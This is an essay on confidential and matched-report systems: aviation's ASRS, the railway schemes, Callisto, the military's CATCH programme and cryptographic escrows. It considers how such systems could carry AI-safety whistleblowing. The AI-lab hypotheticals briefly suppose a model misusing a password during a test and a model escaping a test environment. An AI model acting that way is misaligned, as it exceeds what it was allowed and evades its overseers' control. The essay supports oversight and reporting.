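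The FAA promises not to seek the reports from NASA, and a federal regulation forbids it to use them in enforcement, again except for crimes and accidents. It may still learn of the violation some other way, for instance from radar data or a controller's complaint. In that case it can formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

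- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip supplies the proof. NASA never has to confirm to the FAA that a particular pilot reported.

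The original waiver covered everyone involved in an incident, whether or not they had reported it. To make this work, NASA kept a log of the dates, places and types of incidents for 45 days, without names, and the FAA could ask whether anyone had reported a given event. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing what Bond called "blanket immunity", because the agency thought it was preventing proper enforcement. Aviation groups objected strongly, and Bond settled for a compromise. Today only people who can prove they reported an incident get the waiver.

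The dispute exposed a weakness that the waiver still has. The ban on using reports is a regulation, but the promise to waive penalties is agency policy, set out in a circular that the FAA describes as guidance without the force of law. The FAA grants the waiver and also gains from withdrawing it. The waiver covers only FAA action against a pilot, and the circular does not stop an airline from disciplining its own staff.

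### Use, cost and confidentiality record

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. By April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it generally received more than 10,000 a month and had passed 2.3 million in total. Part of that growth comes from airlines, which forward reports their staff have already made to them. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on the paperwork its reporting systems require, estimates that about 107,000 of 126,000 yearly reports arrive this way, so about 85% now go to the employer before NASA. The number of reports therefore doesn't show how many people avoid their employer, though the independent channel still matters to people who have no airline safety office or distrust the one they have.

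According to the same filing, the processing contract costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. The FAA provides most of the money, so the regulator funds the body that withholds information from it. This arrangement has lasted fifty years, although AOPA noted after a record number of reports in 2017 that the budget had not kept pace.

The FAA says NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality. The FAA sponsors the programme, and its statement would not reflect a leak that nobody noticed. But aviation unions and pilots' groups have watched the system closely since 1976 and would have good reason to publicise a breach. When NASA invited public comments on the programme in 2025, it received 640 and described the support as overwhelming. People who write to defend a programme are not a representative sample of those who could use it, but several commenters said they trust this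 one because NASA has no part in enforcement.

It is harder to show that the reports have made flying safer. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, and some led to visible repairs. Los Angeles airport, for example, agreed to repaint and enlarge taxiway markings after a report that they were confusing. But NASA cannot order a repair, and it acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. When an advisory committee asked about safety benefits in 1979, aviation groups identified significant ones, while the FAA's responses were largely negative. The database also cannot show how common a problem is, since it contains only what people chose to report.

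### Railways and the British schemes

NASA runs a similar system for American railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), on behalf of the Federal Railroad Administration. Unlike ASRS, C3RS requires railway companies to sign agreements with the regulator before their staff can take part. These agreements protect workers who report close calls from discipline by their employer as well as from fines. NASA expects about 4,000 reports a year, all directly from workers. The contract costs about the same as the aviation one, so each C3RS report costs roughly $750. An AI scheme would probably start small too, so it would look expensive beside ASRS if it analysed each report properly.

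In Britain, other kinds of organisation receive confidential reports. A charitable trust runs the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which dates from 1982, takes reports from people in aviation and gets much of its funding from the aviation regulator. CIRAS, a confidential service that began on the railways, relies on subscriptions from transport companies. If a worker reports that a new shift pattern leaves drivers exhausted, for example, CIRAS removes the identifying details, puts the concern to the company and sends the company's answer back to the worker.

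That example is closer to the San Francisco engineer's problem than a misread clearance is, because managers chose the shift pattern. CIRAS shows that companies will pay for a channel that carries complaints about their decisions. But CIRAS cannot make them change those decisions, and a company that dislikes the complaints can stop subscribing unless a regulator or customer expects it to be a member.

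### Who holds AI reports now

AI has no equivalent of ASRS, though several organisations do part of what it does. AIWI, hosted by a German whistleblowers' association, might be the most useful to the engineer at first. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without disclosing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The engineer could ask, without naming the company or the model, whether it is normal to give a model working passwords and live internet access with nobody watching. AIWI also helps insiders find free legal advice and offers grants towards their defence.

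This helps people decide whether to report. The expert cannot inspect the logs or order anyone to monitor them, and may give the wrong answer if the question has to be vague. AIWI urges people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before they report internally.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Organisations can submit accounts of attacks on AI systems and failures in use, which MITRE anonymises and shares with other participants. MITRE's cybersecurity background gives it relevant expertise and experience of handling sensitive reports. The scheme is better suited to a company that wants to warn others than to an employee whose company wants to keep an incident secret.

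The same is true of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives a warning may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing its own models or improving its safeguards.

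These rules solve a problem that ASRS did not have: the participants are competitors. Each wants to know about a rival's failure for commercial as well as safety reasons. The Forum reports that the first year's sharing led to concrete improvements, but it gives no count of the warnings or examples of what changed. It also argues that near misses should usually be shared voluntarily and that taking part should not trigger a legal duty to report. Companies would share more on those terms, but they would also control what the public and regulators learned about events like the unwatched tests, and employees have no say in the arrangement.

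At a meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot modelled on the study of near misses in aviation. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong said that most knowledge about frontier model safety comes from the developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), the pilot would be voluntary, and expert talks will follow with no set timetable.

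The pilot's success could depend on which custodian each country chooses. If governments choose the agencies that enforce their AI laws, they will repeat the FAA's 1975 design. Sharing reports between countries adds a problem that ASRS did not face, because a reporter who trusts one country's safety institute may not trust every government that receives its reports. Removing names before a report is sent abroad would help, as long as the remaining details do not identify the company and the team.

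AI staff may not trust these channels, even if they are well designed. AIWI based its assessment of OpenAI on the text of the policy, and found no commitment to monitor how well the system performs or to report regularly on its use. A well-drafted policy could therefore go unused without staff or the public finding out.

### How far the aviation model fits AI

Pilots use ASRS to report hazards as well as their own mistakes. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, and many describe hazards such as a badly marked runway. But most reports involve some infraction, and the waiver rewards people for reporting their own. The engineer in San Francisco has made no mistake and wants to report a management decision. Four features of ASRS work less well for that kind of report.

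The waiver would be of little use to AI engineers, who have no licence to lose and fear their employer instead. Pilots fear the FAA because it can suspend their licences, so its promise not to punish them removes much of that fear. The railway scheme is a better model for AI because the employer has to make the promise too. But if an AI company refused to sign, its staff would have no protection, and they might be the people who most needed it.

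Removing names from AI incident reports would also defeat much of their purpose. NASA deletes the identities of everyone in an aviation safety report, including people the reporter blames, and pilots can still learn from a misread clearance without knowing who the pilot or airline was. Other AI developers could likewise learn from a report that a company ran a model overnight with nobody watching, but an anonymous company can't be made to start watching its model. For that, the custodian has to contact the company or name it to a regulator, and the company may then work out who made the report.

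The large number of reports and airports also protects pilots. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026 alone, and "Airport ZZZ" could be any of many airports. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a reader who learns that one of them skipped a particular test before an autumn launch may quickly guess which one.

Finally, ASRS deals with honest error. Its waiver excludes deliberate violations, and NASA has no means of investigating them. Launching a model despite a failed test is a deliberate choice, even if the people who decided to launch thought the risk was acceptable. A body with the power to demand documents has to find out whether they were right.

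The analogy is much better when the company is the reporter. Like the pilot, a developer whose model escaped a test environment has made a mistake that others could repeat, and it fears the regulator. A technically skilled public body without enforcement powers could collect such reports, call the engineers, remove the company's name where possible and warn other developers. The regulator could waive fines for inadvertent failures that the company reported promptly, while keeping the power to act on evidence it found elsewhere. The public body could also take reports from engineers about their own mistakes, such as misconfiguring a test environment, if their employers had agreed not to punish them.

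Complaints about an employer's decisions need a different custodian. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability, and aviation already has several. In the longer version of their paper, they count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers. Extra channels can bring in reports that a single one would miss. The same version cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%.

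They also make it easier to choose the wrong one. If the engineer sends the account of the overnight tests to a body that exists only to share lessons, that body may remove the company's name and publish a warning months later, while the tests continue. If an engineer who misconfigured a test environment confesses to a regulator, the regulator may open a case. The learning body therefore needs a rule for reports about continuing danger or deliberate misconduct. It should contact the reporter while it still has their name, explain which authority could act and what legal protection applies there, and ask for consent before passing anything on.

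## Deciding whether a report should wait for a matching one

An employee who complains about the unwatched overnight tests in San Francisco is safer if colleagues complain too, because the employer then finds it harder to single anyone out. Matching is meant to provide that safety by holding each complaint until matching ones arrive.

More people might come forward if their reports were held until a matching one arrived. But people who would have complained openly might also choose this safer option, and their reports could then wait for a match that never comes. Which effect is larger depends on how many people know of the problem and how willing each is to report it alone.

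### How an allegation escrow works

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, worked out the design for sexual harassment at universities. Suppose a professor harasses several students who have never met. One student writes an account that names the professor and deposits it with a custodian, who keeps it sealed and tells nobody, including the university. Months later, a second student deposits a complaint about the same professor, which meets the threshold of two. The custodian then sends both accounts together to the university's investigators as formal complaints. If no second student comes forward, the first account stays sealed.

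The first student therefore never faces the professor alone, and neither student knows when depositing a report whether they are the first or the second. Ayres and Unkovic add that a match can also help victims who are unsure whether what happened to them, such as a professor's lingering hug, was wrong, because learning that someone else objected would settle the doubt. An engineer who has worked at only one AI company may be just as unsure whether running a model unwatched is normal.

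Sealing the reports also makes copied claims less likely. Once an accusation is public, later accusers can borrow its details, either on purpose or because the first account has changed how they see their own experience. An investigator then can't easily tell how much the later accounts add. Depositors can't read one another's reports or find out whether any exist, so they have nothing to copy, and if two of them describe the same behaviour, the similarity is evidence for what they report.

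This reasoning fails if the depositors agreed on a story beforehand, and Ayres and Unkovic accept that collusion may be a bigger risk with an escrow than with public complaints. In a harassment case, an investigator can sometimes rule out collusion because the students attended in different years and live in different cities, but engineers on one testing team talk every day. Two matching reports from the same team would still protect the reporters, but they would be weaker evidence that the reporters reached the same view independently.

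A depositor can tell the custodian at any time to stop waiting and forward the report by itself. Ayres and Unkovic slightly prefer to bar people from withdrawing a deposit for the first year or two, because otherwise someone could deposit a complaint just to see whether it triggered a release, and then cancel it. A manager at an AI company could do this to learn whether staff had complained about a project. Ayres and Unkovic would also make depositors prove that they belong to the institution, and would let the custodian hold back reports that look like bad faith.

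Ayres and Unkovic considered letting each depositor choose a personal threshold, so that the most frightened could wait for a larger group. Suppose five people deposit in turn and ask for thresholds of 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4. The custodian can't release any reports until the fifth deposit, when there are four people who each accept a group of four. The person who asked for only one companion has to wait while two more reports come in. Ayres and Unkovic preferred one threshold for everybody, partly because depositors would struggle to understand why meeting their own threshold wasn't enough.

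Holding a report until a matching one arrives is harder on the accused than an ordinary complaint. A deposit preserves the accuser's account from soon after the events, while an accused professor may hear of it years later and have only memory to rely on. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who fear a false accusation deposit their own version. An AI company could usually reconstruct what happened better than a professor could, provided it still had its logs from the period.

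### A simulation of harassment complaints

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university to see whether an escrow would lead to more or fewer investigations. In their simulation, 13% of professors harass someone. Of all professors, 1% have one victim, 3% have two, 3% have three and 6% have four. Without an escrow, each victim has a 10% chance of complaining directly. Once anyone complains, each victim who had kept silent has a 20% chance of joining in.

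Then they added an escrow with a threshold of two. They assumed that 5% of the victims who would have complained directly deposit a report instead, and that 15% of those who would have kept silent also deposit one. Each victim now has a 9.5% chance of complaining directly (95% of 10%), a 14% chance of depositing (5% of 10% plus 15% of 90%) and a 76.5% chance of doing neither. A direct complaint or two deposits will start an investigation. A professor with four victims escapes only if nobody complains directly and at most one victim deposits:

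0.765⁴ + 4 × 0.14 × 0.765³ = 0.593

That leaves a 40.7% chance of an investigation, against 34.4% without the escrow. The same calculation for the other professors gives these results:

| Victims per professor | Chance of investigation without escrow | Chance with escrow | Deposits that find no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
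| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |
| Average harasser | 27.3% | 31.2% | 74% |

The escrow raises the average chance of an investigation by about a seventh. It also raises the average number of complaints per investigation from 1.58 to 1.71, so investigators have slightly more to work with. But an average of 74% of deposits per professor become orphaned reports, which never find a match. The share of all deposits that are orphaned is lower, about 70%, because professors with more victims attract more deposits. A professor with only one victim is safer with the escrow, because that victim may use it and no one else will ever file a matching report.

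The result reverses when most victims are already willing to report directly. If 70% would do so, the escrow lowers the average chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%, because it can draw in few victims who would otherwise stay silent, while some who would have reported directly use it instead.

Raising the threshold to three is even worse. With the original 10% rate of direct complaints, about 97% of deposits go unmatched and the chance of an investigation drops to roughly 26.5%, slightly below the chance without escrow. A larger group might feel safer and attract more people, but Ayres and Unkovic calculated that a threshold of three would have to draw in nearly 36% of silent victims, instead of 15%, to do as well as a threshold of two. They tried hundreds of other combinations and concluded that two would usually work better than any higher number.

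The outcome also depends on how many direct complainants switch to the escrow. If 10% of victims would complain directly, the escrow stops helping once about 30% of them switch, and if 20% would, that threshold falls to about 15%. But if only 5% would complain directly, investigations rise by 11% even when almost half of them switch.

These percentages are not forecasts. Ayres and Unkovic chose the inputs by informally asking professors and students what they expected and taking the typical answer. The 10% rate has some support, since a survey they cite found that 7% of harassed college students had told a school employee. They had no data for their guesses about who would use an escrow, because no such escrow existed yet. They also left out false complaints and the possibility that the escrow would deter harassers.

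The simulation probably assumes too many victims per harasser, which favours the escrow. Its average is about three, compared with 2.3 in 92 labour arbitration cases that Ayres and Unkovic cite, though the arbitrators may not have known of every victim. The difference matters because most of the escrow's benefit in the table comes from professors with three or four victims.

### The same arithmetic for an AI hazard

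Suppose six people at the San Francisco company know about the overnight tests, and each has a 5% chance of reporting them directly. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. The chance that at least one person reports is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%.

Now suppose that an escrow replaces direct reporting, and that people are much more willing to report when they know they will have company. Each of the six deposits a report with a probability of 30%. If n people know of a hazard and each deposits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching a threshold of k is given by the binomial formula:

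P(at least k deposits) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. For a threshold of two, it is quicker to subtract the chances of no deposits and of exactly one from 1: 1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ = 58.0%. This is more than double the chance that a warning gets out without the escrow. With a threshold of three, the chance is 25.6%, which is no higher than without the escrow.

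| People who know | Someone reports directly | Threshold of 2 reached | Threshold of 3 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.75% | 9.0% | Impossible |
| 3 | 14.3% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 58.0% | 25.6% |
| 12 | 46.0% | 91.5% | 74.7% |

The right threshold depends on the number of witnesses, which the custodian usually doesn't know. A threshold of three works well when a dozen people know about a hazard, but almost never when only three do. Ayres and Unkovic suggest that an escrow for reports of drug side effects might need a threshold of around 10,000, since huge numbers of patients could report and a single bad reaction proves little. Inside an AI company, the group that knows about a hazard may be very small, so any threshold above two risks never being met.

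The example also depends on willingness to report rising from 5% to 30%. With six witnesses and a threshold of two, the escrow is more likely than direct reporting to produce a warning only if each person's willingness rises to at least about 17%. If it rises to just 10%, the chance of a warning falls to 11.4%, less than half of what it was without the escrow. An escrow that staff don't trust could therefore make warnings less likely if it were the only channel.

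An escrow need not be the only channel. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of reporting directly and a further 25% chance of depositing a report in escrow. The chance that a warning gets out is then 63% with six witnesses and 16% with two, and the two-witness figure is higher than with direct reporting alone. In this arithmetic, adding an escrow does no harm as long as the people who would have reported directly still do so. Some may deposit instead, so a custodian should tell depositors plainly that an escrowed report may never reach anyone.

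The formula assumes that people decide independently, and colleagues who share a manager probably don't. If the company fires someone for raising safety concerns, all six may become too afraid to report. In the extreme case where all six always make the same choice, the chance of a release is 30% for any threshold up to six, and the chance of a direct report falls to 5%. The escrow still has an advantage of 25 percentage points, down from 31.5, but its chance of releasing a warning is only about half the 58% calculated for independent decisions.

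### Reports that never find a match

In the six-person example with a threshold of two, a report has a 17% chance of going unmatched because none of the other five people deposits one. With a threshold of three, that chance is 53%. If only two people know of the hazard and the threshold is two, the chance is 70%. Someone whose report goes unmatched has taken the trouble and some of the risk of writing everything down, and may believe that someone is now handling the matter.

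Orphaned reports can also hurt people who never use the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic worry that authorities used to receiving complaints in groups will take a lone complaint less seriously, leaving a harasser safe in practice until a second person complains. An AI regulator that came to expect corroboration might similarly discount a report from an engineer who was the only person able to see a fault.

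The right to report alone is the main remedy, and a custodian can encourage people to use it. Ayres and Unkovic propose that the custodian warn depositors when the legal deadline for bringing a claim is approaching, forcing them to decide whether to report. They also think writing an account may give some people the confidence to report without waiting for a match.

Another partial remedy is to publish the number of sealed reports about each large employer while keeping their contents secret. This would show other witnesses that people use the channel. Ayres and Unkovic would publish on a fixed schedule, so that nobody could link a new report to a recent event, and only for organisations large enough to hide the reporter. A law professor might learn a great deal from one more report at Yale Law School, but very little from one more at Yale University as a whole. Similarly, a count for a whole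 AI company might be safe to publish when a count for its testing team would not be.

They also considered releasing reports about different people in the same department, so that seven complaints about seven mathematics professors would alert the university to a wider problem. They tentatively decided against it because it would complicate both the matching and the explanation to depositors. A broader definition of a match would leave fewer reports unmatched, but any match is hard to define in AI. A custodian could also release unmatched reports on a set date.

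Sealed reports create a legal problem for the organisation that holds them. Under US law, universities and employers are expected to deal with harassment they know about or reasonably should know about, and Ayres and Unkovic expect many employers to fear that a court would hold unopened complaints against them. Partly for this reason, Ayres and Unkovic want a custodian outside the employer's control. An AI company that ran its own escrow might face similar questions if a model hurt someone while the company held two unmatched warnings about it.

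### What happened when people used matching

The closest thing to a controlled test in Ayres and Unkovic's article involves a different kind of escrow, used to settle lawsuits. Each side gives a sealed offer to a third party, who announces a deal only if the offers overlap. Linda Babcock and Claudia Landeo tested this with students at Carnegie Mellon University and found that adding the option made bargaining substantially more efficient. Nebraska offered a similar scheme to real litigants from 2001 until 2004. They deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled this way, apparently because the other side usually made no offer. The experiment supplied both parties, but in practice the second may never take part, and someone reporting a hazard may not even know whether a second witness exists.

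Callisto, the non-profit that uses lawyers as go-betweens, has tried matching reports from survivors of sexual assault. In its first system, which ran through universities, students could save a dated record, send it to the university, or have the university notified only if another student named the same person. In its description of a pilot, the New York Health Foundation says the website had 3,528 visitors in the 2018–19 academic year and users created 280 records. More than 30 cases went directly to the university officials who investigate sexual misconduct.

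The foundation adds that 87 records "were submitted into a match". Its summary doesn't make clear whether 87 people asked for matching or 87 records were matched. If they only asked, about a third of the people who made a record were interested in waiting for someone else. If the records were matched, the share is nearly a third of all records, which is close to the share of deposits matched in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation. The first reading seems more likely.

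Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) repeat a figure from Callisto's own 2018 report, that users of the campus system were six times as likely to report an assault. People who seek out a website about reporting were probably already more likely to report, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the website changed anyone's mind. In the foundation's account, nearly 44% of survey respondents had used the site for information about their reporting options. Clear information may have helped some of them more than the matching did.

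The campus system depended on the universities, and that caused trouble. Callisto's chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, told Arrieta and Crivellini Eger that "schools are part of the problem". Contract delays led Callisto to replace three planned partners in New York State with two others, though one of the three joined later. Where the misconduct office alone decided whether to adopt the system, the arrangement caused friction and the system was used less. Some administrators also saw little point in matching because they thought the perpetrators might come from outside the university.

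Callisto therefore stopped relying on universities to adopt its system. Since October 2023 it has offered a national version, Callisto Vault, to anyone with an active email address at a US college or university. Callisto asks survivors for the state where the assault happened, a way to contact them, and a unique identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle. It encrypts the entries. When two entries match, a legal options counsellor checks them and contacts each survivor separately. The survivors then decide whether to meet, go to the police, complain to a university or do nothing.

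The counsellor's check is necessary because assailants often enter their own social media handles, as Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report. Ayres and Unkovic feared this kind of fishing, in which people try to find out whether they have been reported. Designers of an AI escrow should expect managers to try it too.

Ayres and Unkovic wanted matched reports to go straight to the authorities, so that each reporter could count on the other's report being sent too. Callisto lets survivors decide, after they learn of a match, whether to file a complaint. This may attract more reports from people who aren't ready to commit, but a match can then end with no complaint.

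### The US military's matching programme

The best figures on matching come from Catch a Serial Offender (CATCH), a program the US military has run since August 2019. According to the Sexual Assault Prevention and Response Office's *Catch a Serial Offender (CATCH) Program* (2026), a victim contacts a response coordinator, who issues a username and password that expire after 30 days. The victim then describes the suspect on a website without giving their own name, and only one field is compulsory. Investigators at a central headquarters, away from the victim's base, compare the entry with others and with law-enforcement databases.

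If investigators find a match, a trained representative contacts the victim, using details that the coordinator stored in a separate system. The victim can still refuse to take part, and the investigators learn the victim's name only if the victim agrees. The military keeps each entry for ten years unless the victim leaves the programme, which they can do at any time.

Unlike Ayres and Unkovic's rules, CATCH's rules allow an entry to match an existing investigation as well as another victim's entry, so one victim's entry may be enough for a match. The Coast Guard, which also takes part in CATCH, describes checks against national and military crime databases. This should leave fewer entries unmatched than comparing entries only with each other.

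The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest totals, and the Sexual Assault Prevention and Response Office's *FY24 Annual Report* gives earlier ones. Subtracting the earlier totals from the latest shows how the match rate has changed. The fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Period | Entries | Matches | Entries per match |
|---|---|---|---|
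| August 2019 to September 2023 | 2,309 | 109 | 21 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 690 | 46 | 15 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 572 | 48 | 12 |
| Whole programme | 3,571 | 203 | 18 |

Entries to CATCH fell in the last year, but matches did not. This should happen as an escrow ages, because each new entry can be compared with more old ones. The military also opened the programme in 2024 to people who had left the service without reporting, and to victims who don't want to make an official report, which may have changed the mix of entries. The operators of a new matching system should expect to wait years before they can judge its success. Most CATCH entries remain unmatched, even though the programme can compare them with police files.

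Many victims give up before making an entry. Only about a third of those who ask a coordinator for a password go on to use it, and in 2024 the cumulative figure was 40%. Some may change their minds, and others may not trust a system to keep them anonymous when they must enter it through a military office. In the Department of War's 2025 survey, only 41% of women and 64% of men on active duty said they would trust the military to protect their privacy after a sexual assault. The Sexual Assault Prevention and Response Office is looking for ways to improve the system so that more people finish.

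Neither annual report's account of CATCH gives the number of matched victims who agreed to take part in an investigation or the number of suspects who faced charges. In fiscal year 2025, 598 service members turned a confidential report into one that the authorities could investigate. Most of them must have had a reason other than a match, because there were only 48 matches that year, and some of those may not have led anyone to change their report.

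A second victim's report also can't guarantee that anyone will act. In *Pentagon Program Seeks Victims' Help in Catching Serial Sex Offenders* (2019), an outside critic named Christensen called CATCH a good idea, but said the military also had to protect people who report and do better at prosecuting offenders. According to the military's own figures for 2018, more than 60% of those who reported had suffered retaliation or other negative experiences. In the 2025 survey, the most common reasons for staying silent included believing that nothing would be done and fearing a backlash from colleagues. Matching might ease the fear of a backlash, but it can persuade people that something will be done only if those who receive matched reports have a record of acting on them.

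### Which AI reports should wait

CATCH draws on more than a million service members and finds about one match a week. An escrow for frontier AI companies would draw on a far smaller workforce, spread over a few employers, and might go a year or more without a match. One release about a serious hazard could still justify running the escrow, but the custodian would have to choose carefully which reports it encouraged people to deposit.

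Waiting for a matching report is most suitable for practices that continue for months and that several people witness. OpenAI's old exit agreements are a nearly ideal example. Many departing employees saw the same terms, so matching their reports would have been easy. Each feared losing a large sum by speaking first, and a few months' delay would not have put anyone in physical danger. A copy of the agreement would have proved the claim without a second witness, so matching would have helped by protecting reporters as a group rather than by making them more credible.

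A report about a manager who repeatedly presses staff to soften test results is another good candidate for waiting. There may be no document proving the pressure, so the manager can dismiss a single complaint as a misunderstanding. As people join and leave the team, more of them witness the behaviour, which gives an old report more chances of a match. The same is true of a report about a company that habitually launches models before completing its safety tests.

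Matching is a poor choice for a single event that only one or two people saw, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's escape from a test environment. With so few witnesses, a second report is unlikely, and waiting for one may delay the warning until it is too late. Logs can often corroborate the first report instead. These reports should go at once to a recipient who can act, with whatever protection the law and the custodian can give the reporter.

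The overnight tests fall in between. They happen repeatedly and about six people know of them, which favours matching, but a model could do serious damage on any of those nights. A custodian could ask each depositor whether someone could be hurt before a second person reports the tests. If so, the custodian should advise against waiting and explain how to report immediately. If the engineer still won't report alone, a deposit with a threshold of two is better than silence, provided the engineer can release it as soon as the danger grows.

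A custodian could also compare entries with official records, as CATCH does. California receives incident reports from AI companies. If a company reported that a model had misused a password during a test, and a sealed deposit described the same company's unwatched tests, the two could count as a match without a report from a second insider. The custodian would need lawful access to the state's reports, which are exempt from public-records requests, and would have to ask the engineer's permission before telling the state about the match.

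## Matching reports that the operator cannot read

A custodian that matches sealed reports by reading them can also leak them, lose them to a hacker or be forced to give them to a court. An engineer who deposits an account of the overnight tests has to trust the custodian until a match arrives, which may take years. Encryption can reduce the trust required by keeping each report unreadable until then.

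Callisto, the non-profit for survivors of sexual assault, published an influential design of this kind in a 2018 paper, *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues). In this design, no Callisto employee can ever see who made a report or whom it accuses. Outside lawyers can see this information, but only after another user names the same perpetrator.

### How Callisto compares names without seeing them

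Encryption locks a text with a key, which is a very large number. Ordinary encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can lock a text with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Callisto uses both kinds of encryption. It also needs a way to detect when two people have named the same perpetrator, without letting anyone read the names.

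Suppose Ana wants to report a professor whose mobile number she knows. If her computer scrambled the number with a public formula, Callisto could compare the scrambled results, but anyone could discover the number by putting every possible phone number through the same formula and looking for a result on file. There are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tried a million a second would finish in under three hours.

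Callisto therefore mixes in a secret number, s, which it keeps on a separate key server. Ana's computer has to use s without learning it, and the server must not learn the phone number. The tool for this is an oblivious pseudorandom function, and a common version works like this:

1. Ana's computer turns the phone number into a number h, picks a random number r and sends hʳ to the server. Because r is random, hʳ reveals nothing about h.
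2. The server raises what it received to the power s and returns hʳˢ.
3. The computer removes r, which leaves hˢ.

With this kind of arithmetic, nobody can feasibly work out s from h and hˢ. Everyone who enters the same phone number gets the same hˢ, whatever r their computer picked, but nobody can calculate hˢ without the server's help.

Ana's computer uses this value to derive a match tag and two numbers, a and k, which define the straight line Y = aX + k. The number k is also a key. The computer then calculates one point on the line, using an X that depends on Ana's account. If Beth later reports the same professor, her computer derives the same tag and line, but her account gives a different point.

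Ana's computer encrypts her report with a fresh random key and encrypts that key with k. It then uses the lawyers' public key to encrypt the result and her point together. It sends all this to Callisto's database but leaves the tag readable. The database looks for identical tags, which show that two reports name the same person without revealing who it is.

### A worked example with small numbers

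Callisto does its arithmetic with a 78-digit prime number, and numbers wrap round when they reach it, like hours on a clock. If the prime were 23, then 23 would become 0 and 27 would become 4.

Suppose the professor's phone number gives a slope of 4 and a key of 7, so the line is Y = 4X + 7. Ana's account gives X = 3, so her point is (3, 19). Beth's gives X = 5, and 4 × 5 + 7 = 27, which wraps round to 4, so her point is (5, 4).

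A lawyer who had only Ana's point would know that 3a + k = 19. A key of 7 with a slope of 4 fits, as does a key of 1 with a slope of 6 or a key of 10 with a slope of 3. Each of the 23 possible keys fits with some slope, so the lawyer could not rule any of them out.

With both points, the lawyer can calculate the slope:

a = (4 − 19) ÷ (5 − 3) = −15 ÷ 2

On this clock −15 is the same as 8, so the slope is 4. The key is then 19 − 4 × 3 = 7, which opens both reports.

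If Ana reports the same professor again, her computer produces the same point, so she can't complete a match by herself. A threshold of three would need a curve that takes three points to determine, such as a parabola. Callisto chose two, partly because it thought people in distress would struggle to choose a number themselves.

Phone numbers change and people have several accounts, so Callisto lets users enter more than one identifier for a perpetrator. The computer makes a separate tag for each identifier, and reports match if they share any one tag. After a match, the lawyer can add missing identifiers so that later reports match more easily.

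### Who can open a report, and what they could do wrong

When two tags match, a Callisto lawyer who manages the network of outside lawyers can open only the user's state, the type of misconduct and the perpetrator's industry in each entry. These details are enough to assign each user a suitable lawyer, who then opens the full report.

Outside lawyers hold the keys because a court could demand the reports. If a Callisto employee had a key, Callisto would have to make that employee open the reports and hand them over. An outside lawyer who receives a report from someone seeking legal advice can refuse because the report is privileged. Before a match, nobody is supposed to be able to open a report.

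Users must still trust their own devices, the key server and the lawyers. Encryption can't protect a report from spyware that records it as the user types, so an engineer shouldn't write one on a company laptop. Each outside lawyer can also open any matched report, so every lawyer who joins the network is another person who could leak one.

If the key server's secret number leaked, an attacker with a copy of the database could go back to trying every phone number and find out who had been accused. The reports would stay encrypted, because decrypting them also requires a lawyer's private key. Callisto splits the secret number between two servers with different administrators, so an attacker would have to break into both. The servers also limit how many requests they answer.

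A dishonest lawyer is harder to guard against. In the published design, a lawyer with an ordinary user account could put one suspect's phone number through the key server and derive k. With a copy of the database, the lawyer could then open a report about that suspect without waiting for a match. Limiting the number of requests would not stop this attack, because it needs only one request.

Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019), in *Cryptography for #MeToo*, found three further weaknesses. A user who tampers with the software can attach a false identity to a report, either to supply both reports in a match or to frame someone else. A user working with whoever runs the database can count the reports about a named person. The key server's operator can see when each user files, which may be enough to identify the subject if a report arrives the day after an incident.

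### Sharing the custodian's job among several organisations

In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues divide the work among organisations with different interests, ideally in different countries. Each organisation holds a fragment of every report, and they compare reports by computing jointly on the fragments, a technique called secure multi-party computation. With five organisations, an attacker who took over two could not read any report, but three organisations acting together could read every report, whether or not it had a match.

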